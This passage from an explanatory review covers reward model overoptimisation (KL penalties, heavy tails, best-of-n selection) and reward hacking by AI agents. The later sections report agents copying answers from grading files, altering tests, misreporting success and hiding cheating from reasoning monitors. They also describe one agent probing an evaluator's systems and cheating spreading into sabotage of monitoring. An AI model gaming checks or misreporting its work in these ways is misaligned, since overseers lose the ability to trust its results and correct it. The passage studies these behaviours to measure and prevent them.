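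If so, fresh data should help, since new labels would cover the kinds of response the optimised model now produces. If developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the reinforcement-learning curve gains a term $b\,d\ln k$, provided the constants stay the same and the distances are additive. Taken literally, this would make the highest achievable gold score proportional to $k$. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula must break down when the stages are short enough.

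The main weakness of the experiment is that the "true" reward was itself a model. This gold model had the same general design as the proxies, and its judgements may have been easier or harder to imitate than people's. It also made errors, so a bad response that both models scored highly would have counted as a success. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its training data, but not whether those labels match what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and said the curves might not hold for models that could.

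*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) suggests that the pattern does not depend on having a separate reward model, since it appeared in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. Success was again measured with a model, this time by how often GPT-4 preferred the new responses. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

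### Huge rewards at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues, whose threshold theorems describe selection by a minimum score, found that what a KL penalty can guarantee also depends on the tail.

Suppose that scores under the base policy follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent 3. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these responses average 1,500. If a new policy draws one response in 150 from this group, and relative probabilities within the group and outside it stay the same, the average score rises by 10. The new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.098 nats, less than that from choosing the better of two responses. If instead one response in 150,000 scores above a million, the average again rises by 10, but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats.

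In general, a policy that puts probability $c/t$ on responses scoring above $t$ gains at least about $c$ on average, and its cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P_0(U>t)}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability under the base policy. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/P_0(U>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as $t$ increases. With an exponential tail it grows in proportion to $t$, and the cost levels off near $c$. If scores were exponential with mean 1, the cheapest way to raise the average by 10 would cost 7.6 nats.

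Kwa and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The second theorem covers light-tailed distributions, where limiting the divergence also limits the mean, and the mean can change only slightly if the divergence is close to zero.

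The third theorem extends the first to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Suitable next-token probabilities can therefore produce any distribution over finished texts. Raising the probabilities of all the high-scoring texts by the same factor also adds no divergence beyond what the change in scores requires.

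Together these results describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If real quality is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed, there are policies with an enormous average score, almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in quality. The penalised objective then has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is. This can happen even when quality and error are dependent.

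Independence matters for the fourth theorem, which is the optimistic one. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The last step of the published proof seems to assume this conclusion, but there is a short direct argument. The best policy weights each response by

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

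When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor cancels out of the distribution of $V$. Quality is then weighted by $e^{V/\beta}$ alone, so average quality rises towards its upper limit as $\beta$ decreases. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal, average quality is $1/\beta$ and the policy's divergence from the base is $1/\beta^2$, so a divergence of 100 nats gives an average quality of 10.

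The tails must be light enough for the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ to be finite at every $\beta$. With an exponential error of mean 1, this average becomes infinite once $\beta$ falls to 1, so no best policy exists from that point on. If quality is standard normal, average quality then cannot exceed 1, the same ceiling as under a minimum score.

The first and third theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the Pareto example, the base policy produces a response scoring above a million once in $10^{18}$ samples, so the samples used in training would probably never include one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, in which case quality might still improve.

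They are more worried when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level. Suppose a model can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how severe each exploit is. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, making them rarer would greatly reduce the reward. Letting ordinary quality decline reduces it only slightly and allows more severe exploits at the same divergence.

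### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text written by a language model.

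Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that would get high scores from Starling. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats, yet this would raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a developer could choose the highest-scoring of about 1.7 million responses.

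These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they cover only two models and one search method. A stronger search might find larger scores. OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

If the tails are light, the fourth theorem seems to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. Pushing a model towards responses that the reward model overrates may also activate features that people dislike, making those responses worse than average. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

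### A penalty that notices rare extremes

The KL penalty overlooks a small group of greatly amplified responses because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio instead:

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

In the Pareto example, moving the exploit from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.098 to 0.0002 nats but raises $D_2$ from 10.7 to 17.6. If scores under the base policy have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$, so limiting $D_2$ also limits the average score.

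Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove bounds of this kind for a family of distributions whose tails satisfy

$$P_0(|U|\ge t) \le 2\,e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$$

for some constant $K$. The tail is heavy when $\theta$ is below 1. For any Rényi order above 1, the rise in average score is then at most of order $(D+\text{constant})^{1/\theta}$, where $D$ is the divergence. The Rényi divergence of best-of-$n$ is roughly $\ln n$, so its average score grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. With $\theta = 1/2$, going from 1,000 responses to a million would roughly quadruple the bound.

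Power laws fall outside this family, but best-of-$n$ still limits the damage because it cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely. In the Pareto example, where the KL penalty allows unlimited scores, the best of 1,000 responses would score about 13.5 on average, and the best of a million about 135.

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with both penalties, and report that the Rényi penalty kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together. In one set of experiments, they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, because common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In another set, they attacked the reward model with chosen tokens.

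All these bounds limit the score, which keeps rewards from growing without limit. But a policy with a modest score can still give bad answers if the top-ranked responses are worse than those ranked just below them.

### Checking the top of the ranking

The most direct way to find out is to look at the quality of the highest-scoring responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of responses at quantile $u$ of the score. The average quality of the best of $n$ is then

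$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Only the order of the scores matters. As $n$ grows, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates on the highest scores. With $n = 64$, the selected sample comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time.

Suppose a language model writes programs and a reward model scores them. Half of the programs in the bottom 90% by score are correct, as are 80% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, but only 20% of those in the top 1%. A random program is correct 52% of the time. The highest-scoring of 17 programs is correct 66% of the time, which is the best rate for any sample size. The rate falls to 52% with 64 programs and 25% with 256. Testing how well the reward model ranks typical pairs of programs would barely reveal the problem.

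Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ can turn down only if $Q$ does, and that it can't have more turning points than $Q$. They also show that a fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $n$ is around $1/\delta$. A developer who sees quality still rising at $n = 32$ therefore knows very little about quality at $n = 1{,}000$.

In simulations, scoring errors that were larger for bad responses caused the worst failures, even when the errors were normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 512 responses could be worse than one chosen at random. In one failing case, the score still ranked 82.8% of response pairs correctly.

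Failures were much rarer in real data. The researchers used a public collection called PPE, with 32 responses per prompt from four language models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and coding. They paired each task with each of 13 reward models, for 65 combinations. In six combinations, all involving coding, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average.

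| Reward model (coding task) | Best $n$, up to 32 | Accuracy lost by $n = 32$ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

A developer using any of the last three models would have done better to accept the first program. Nemotron did poorly despite its 340 billion parameters, although larger reward models were safer in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Starling also did poorly, even though Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tail in the scores of a Starling reward model of the same size. That fits their suspicion that the relationship between error and quality causes much of the harm.

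A separate test used 256 answers per problem from a model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu, received only the answers to the harder set, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 6 points at $n = 256$. Removing the question but keeping the usual conversation format produced no clear decline, so the change of format may partly explain the drop.

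The researchers then checked whether such failures were predictable, using half of each data set to choose a limit on $n$ and the other half to test it. The accuracy of the top-scoring responses predicted very well where a limit would help. So did the ordinary measure of how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always taking the best of 32 on the six faulty combinations, but by less than one point on average across all 65. The method requires responses already marked right or wrong, which are easier to get for coding than for advice.

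### Optimistic and pessimistic selection

Instead of limiting $n$, a developer can choose less aggressively among the candidates. Soft best-of-$n$ picks a response at random, with probability proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$. Inference-time pessimism, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses weights that grow only in proportion to the score, so an extreme score has less influence.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, move between these two rules according to the prompt. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, they weight each response by

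$$w = \left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{U}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The weights become exponential as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and are linear at $\alpha = 2$. With exponential weights and $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5. At the same $\beta$, the ratio is 2.9 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1.8 for $\alpha = 2$.

The method sets $\alpha$ from the spread of the top scores for each prompt. It moves towards the cautious rule when many responses score close to the maximum, and towards the aggressive rule when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, although scores that cannot exceed 1 have no heavy tail in the usual sense.

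The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. As $n$ rose to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ and its soft version typically rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and did not decline later. The result was similar on a test of general helpfulness, where another reward model's scores were treated as the true reward.

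The method needs no marked answers, so it is easy to use, but it cannot distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones. Many responses near the maximum could mean that the reward model is easy to fool or that the question is easy. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores did not usefully predict which combinations would fail. However, they measured the spread differently and could not run a controlled comparison with Best-of-Tails. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and that the rule for setting $\alpha$ is a heuristic.

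### Is best-of-n optimal?

Huang and colleagues had a theoretical reason for preferring pessimism. They assumed that the reward model's mean squared error is small on responses from the base policy, and judged selection rules by how much expected quality they lose compared with a good reference policy. Their pessimistic rule is optimal by this standard, but best-of-$n$, even with the best choice of $n$, is optimal only in special cases, such as when answers are either right or wrong.

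Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different standard. They measure success by the win rate, or how often the chosen response beats one from the base policy (ties count half), and the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner. They argue that developers rarely observe a numerical quality for an open-ended answer, and that doubling every score changes the squared error without changing which response wins. Under these assumptions, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' rule can be arbitrarily worse.

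The two results are compatible because each concerns a different summary statistic. Suppose a system's answers are slightly better than the base model's 95% of the time and disastrous the other 5%. Its win rate is 95% no matter how bad the disastrous answers are. Sriraman and Block also prove that a reward model with few wrong comparisons can still lead to large losses in expected quality. Win rate is a reasonable target for a chatbot whose answers differ mainly in style, but it would be a poor one for a system that gives medical advice.

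They agree with Huang and colleagues that best-of-$n$ exploits the reward model's mistakes when $n$ is too large. They propose a modified rule that penalises responses whose probability rises too far above its level under the base policy, and they prove that its win rate does not decline as $n$ grows. They also point out that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-$n$ mostly did better than the pessimistic rule or needed fewer samples. But tuning $n$ requires some evidence of true quality, which is scarce when a developer relies on a reward model.

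A team at Apple compared best-of-$n$ with a different limit, the highest average score that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the best policy for a penalty $\beta$ gains exactly

$$E_\pi[U] - E_{\pi_0}[U] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

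For this policy, $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ equals $U/\beta$ minus a constant. Averaging it over $\pi$ gives the first divergence, and averaging it over $\pi_0$ gives the negative of the second. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the constant. Developers can estimate the limit before training, using only responses from the base model and their scores.

On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ came close to the limit. The reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short, so they moved further from the base model than their scores required. But best-of-$n$ takes $n$ times the computation on every prompt. The limit also applies to the score that the method optimises, so getting closer to it is an advantage only while that score tracks quality.

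### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models may cancel out some of their individual mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the gap between the result of optimising an average of $k$ reward models and that of optimising the true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. They also show that a faulty reward does more harm when its errors are larger or $\beta$ is smaller, so averaging should matter most when optimisation is strong.

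The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part they all share and a part of its own, each with a variance of 0.5. Averaging $k$ models gives an error with variance

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{k}$$

which falls from 1 with one model to 0.6 with five, and never below 0.5. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. If the people who made those comparisons liked confident answers too much, every model will learn to like them. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

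A more pessimistic developer could use the lowest score in the group instead of the average. A response then needs a high score from every model, which protects against one model overrating it. But a response that every model overrates still passes, and a single model can block an excellent answer by wrongly giving it a low score.

### What clipping costs

The simplest protection against huge false rewards is to cap the reward for each response. A capped reward has no heavy tail, so the KL penalty cannot fail as it does in the Pareto example. If developers cap only the average reward, a policy can reach the cap with a few extreme responses and almost no divergence, without improving its ordinary answers.

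Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping creates a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Their example is an agent that trades stocks. Suppose it can choose the trade from the value-at-risk example, which gains £1 with probability 99% and loses £150 otherwise, or one that gains 50p for certain. The first loses 51p on average. If its developers clip every reward to between −10 and 10, the first trade appears to earn

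$$0.99\times 1 - 0.01\times 10 = 0.89$$

and the agent will choose it. It will also turn down a 2% chance of £1,000, which is worth £20 on average but only 20p after clipping. Replacing each gain or loss of size $x$ with $\ln(1+x)$, and keeping its sign, is gentler than a fixed limit, but the agent would still choose the losing trade.

Clipping is less of a problem when extreme scores are mostly mistakes. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1, and the agents still learn to play. A reward model's highest scores may be mostly mistakes, but its lowest scores may correctly identify responses that would do serious harm. Developers could cap only the high scores, which would remove the extra reward for extreme exploits and keep the full penalty for the lowest-scoring responses.

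## AI agents that raise the score without doing the task

When a language model works as an agent, writing software or operating a computer, developers often score it with an automatic test instead of a learned reward model. The score $U$ is one for a pass and zero for a fail, while the true value $V$ depends on whether the agent did the task as the task's designer intended. Reward hacking means passing the test some other way, such as by copying a leaked answer, altering the tests or inventing results that the tests do not check.

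Most known cases of this cheating come from evaluations, where the agent receives no reward. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the cheating is evidence of what a model learned in training, where similar tests probably determined its reward.

### What different studies can show

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a task and count how often agents take it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), they gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. This does not mean that agents cheat on most ordinary work, because

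$$P(\text{cheating}) = P(\text{shortcut exists}) \times P(\text{agent takes it} \mid \text{shortcut exists})$$

and planting a shortcut sets the first factor to one. If 1% of ordinary tasks had an equally tempting shortcut, and the other 99% had none, the same agents would cheat on about 0.6% of them.

Evaluators can also read transcripts, the records of what an agent did, from tasks that nobody designed as traps. These cases are more realistic, but the count depends on what reviewers notice. METR searched the same set of one model's runs in two ways. It found three cases by looking at unusually high scores and four by asking a language model to read the transcripts. Two cases appeared in both searches, so METR found five different cases. If the two methods miss cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the total is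 higher.

To learn whether training causes the behaviour, researchers have to train models themselves, some in settings that reward cheating and others in settings that don't. These experiments can establish a cause, but researchers often make cheating unusually easy to learn, so the effect may be smaller in commercial training.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Tasks were either independent, with each counted separately, or chained in sequences of up to seven, where later tasks needed the results of earlier ones. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

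A grader outside the agent's reach recalculated the answers, and separate rules flagged exploits in the logs, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit. For example, an agent using OpenAI's o3 copied correct answers from a grading file that its instructions never mentioned. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Task success (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, hard tasks (%) |
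|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | **88.5** | **0.0** | **1.2** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | **0.0** | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Somebody who compared success rates alone would think o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost equally good.

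The hard tasks had the same shortcuts as the standard ones, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard tasks. The rate also rose in longer chains, with a jump at five tasks, where agents first faced checks they could not run themselves. Thaman ran only five chains per model at each length, so the position of the jump is uncertain.

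Thaman removed opportunities for exploits by hiding grading files, protecting the tests and verifying each step. This cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Training also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero was trained directly with reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was far higher on all four kinds of job. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but not as a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differed in other ways. The example answers may have made V3 less likely to use exploits.

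The rates are lower bounds. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but that result is compatible with exploits in almost 6% of unflagged runs, nearly as high as the average rate.

### From o3 to the models of 2026

In 2025, METR observed that o3 cheated far more often on some tasks than on others. *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces METR's counts for an early version of the model, which cheated in eight of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in all 21 runs. METR suggests that agents cheated more on RE-Bench because they could read the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder.

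In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past evaluations for cheating by AI agents. It found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks but failed attempts were much more common. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on one public set of security puzzles and 4.8% of runs on a private set of tasks about known software flaws.

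*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes more elaborate behaviour since then. The review comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of danger from advanced AI. It reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. When evaluators block one way to cheat, agents often look for another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get better scores on their assigned tests.

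Agents also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened checks on their work. According to Rogero, Transluce classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in its security evaluations tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an extreme case in which the institute had accidentally set an impossible task. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that one of them, GPT-5.4, had an attempted cheating rate of 14.1%.

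In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Grok's rate was 78%. These figures can't show whether cheating has increased since Thaman's experiment, because the opportunities to cheat were different.

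It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other, and a third in which they cheated less. AISI saw no clear trend and concludes that the details of training matter as well as capability. More capable agents could do more damage even if they cheat no more often, because their methods may be harder to detect.

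### Faulty tests, unclear instructions and training

One explanation is that the tests are faulty. An agent can copy an answer only if it was left in the workspace, and Thaman's changes to the environment prevented most exploits. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few tasks, which also suggests that those tasks were faulty. But faulty tests do not explain why models behave so differently on identical tasks, or why people seldom cheat in the same way. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards high scores, yet in 2025 it knew of only one person who had cheated as the models did. However, people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

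Agents may also cheat because they misunderstand what is allowed. CAISI found that some of its own instructions were ambiguous or incomplete. It says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had not told agents they couldn't look up published solutions to the security puzzles. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, and some may have sincerely thought it was acceptable.

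Clearer instructions have helped less than this explanation would predict. METR added different sentences to one task and ran o3 20 times with each version:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95 |
| Do not cheat | 80 |
| Do not reward hack | 70 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70 |

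With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, and METR might have missed a moderate benefit. But a plain prohibition did not stop the behaviour. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid.

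A third explanation is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, including exploits the tests miss. Besides the two DeepSeek models, Thaman compared models from the same company at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in each case the model that relied more on this training cheated more. Rogero describes a more direct experiment, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 what users wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then made the two conflict. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded.

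However, reward-based training does not always produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat on them. Other kinds of training can also produce cheating. Rogero gives the example of a system that learned from labelled chest scans to identify pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

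The explanations are compatible. A faulty test creates the opportunity to cheat, unclear instructions may make cheating seem legitimate, and training affects how readily a model does it. The best-supported claim is that closing loopholes reduces cheating, and the least supported is that better instructions alone would be enough.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Learning to exploit coding tests can make an agent misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

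*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple, publicly available environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on tests for other misconduct. Training in an environment without the loopholes reduced the problem.

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploits are acceptable. An exploit then counts as following instructions, so training should not also teach the model to defy instructions. Rogero says that nobody fully understands why this works and that researchers have found gaps in the protection. The method also leaves the model skilled at exploiting tests.

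*Shallow Beliefs* tried to give a model similar protection by training it on artificial documents designed to change its beliefs. The model's behaviour suggested that it had adopted the intended belief, but learning to cheat still led to other misconduct. The documents also made the model more likely to disrupt monitoring even before it had learned to cheat. Adding inoculation prompting still helped.

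How far the behaviour spreads may depend on the model. When EleutherAI trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models began cheating on other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

Developers could instead penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warned in 2025 that this would also reward cheating that the monitor cannot detect. The number of detected cases is a proxy too, so it may fall because agents have become more honest or better at hiding their cheating. METR prefers to fix the scoring function each time a monitor finds an exploit.

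Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of its cheating. In Thaman's experiment, models that showed their reasoning explained 72% of their exploits openly, so monitoring that reasoning would miss the other 28%. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and that some wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### One agent and three capability estimates

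METR summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(L/h)^b}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

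In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how it counted the runs with cheating.

Suppose an agent attempts ten 8-hour tasks and ten 32-hour tasks. It solves six of the 8-hour tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails two. It solves three of the 32-hour tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

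| How the evaluator counts cheating | Assumption about an honest attempt | Horizon in the example (hours) | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | The agent would have failed | 12.5 | 11.3 (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Not at all; those runs are dropped | The agent would have done as well as in other runs of that length | 32 | 71 (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | The agent would have succeeded | 283 | More than 270 |

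When cheating counts as success, the example agent succeeds on 80% of the shorter tasks and 70% of the longer ones. The curve of success rate against task length is then so shallow that it falls to 50% only at almost nine times the length of the longest task.

Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks, so dropping runs in which the agent cheated probably makes it look too capable. Counting those runs as failures can make it look less capable than it is, since the o3 agent that copied answers from a grading file solved the same task honestly once Thaman had removed the file. Evaluators could close the loophole and run the task again, but that takes time and the agent may find another.

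METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Simple success rates have the same weakness. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If an agent with that record had a success rate of 70%, it would have worked out the answer in about 26% of runs. We would still not know how many of the problems with retrieved solutions it could have solved unaided. Scale AI, another evaluator, ran a more direct check by blocking a website that hosted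 many benchmarks. CAISI's *Background* reports that this lowered models' performance by about 15%.

CAISI's guidance from December 2025 treats cheating mainly as a problem of measurement. Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. On this definition, it does not matter whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The guidance suggests three practices:

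- review transcripts for cheating, using AI tools to help people search them;
- close loopholes and state the rules clearly;
- agree on standard conditions for each benchmark, such as whether agents may use the internet.

CAISI also advises evaluators to enforce the rules they state, because otherwise an agent can raise its score by ignoring them. Where cheating is common, it suggests using a language model to detect violations and automatically counting those runs as failures. This makes comparisons fairer to models that follow the rules, but the score then measures whether a model follows the rules as well as its ability.

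Tighter restrictions can also create errors. An agent without internet access can't copy a published solution, but it also can't consult documentation that a human programmer would use. CAISI therefore runs its coding evaluations offline and allows limited internet access in its security evaluations. It also found that it had run one popular coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so the results were not comparable.

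Even when agents earn their scores without cheating, high scores on tasks with automatic tests may be weak evidence of how well they do work that is harder to check. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.
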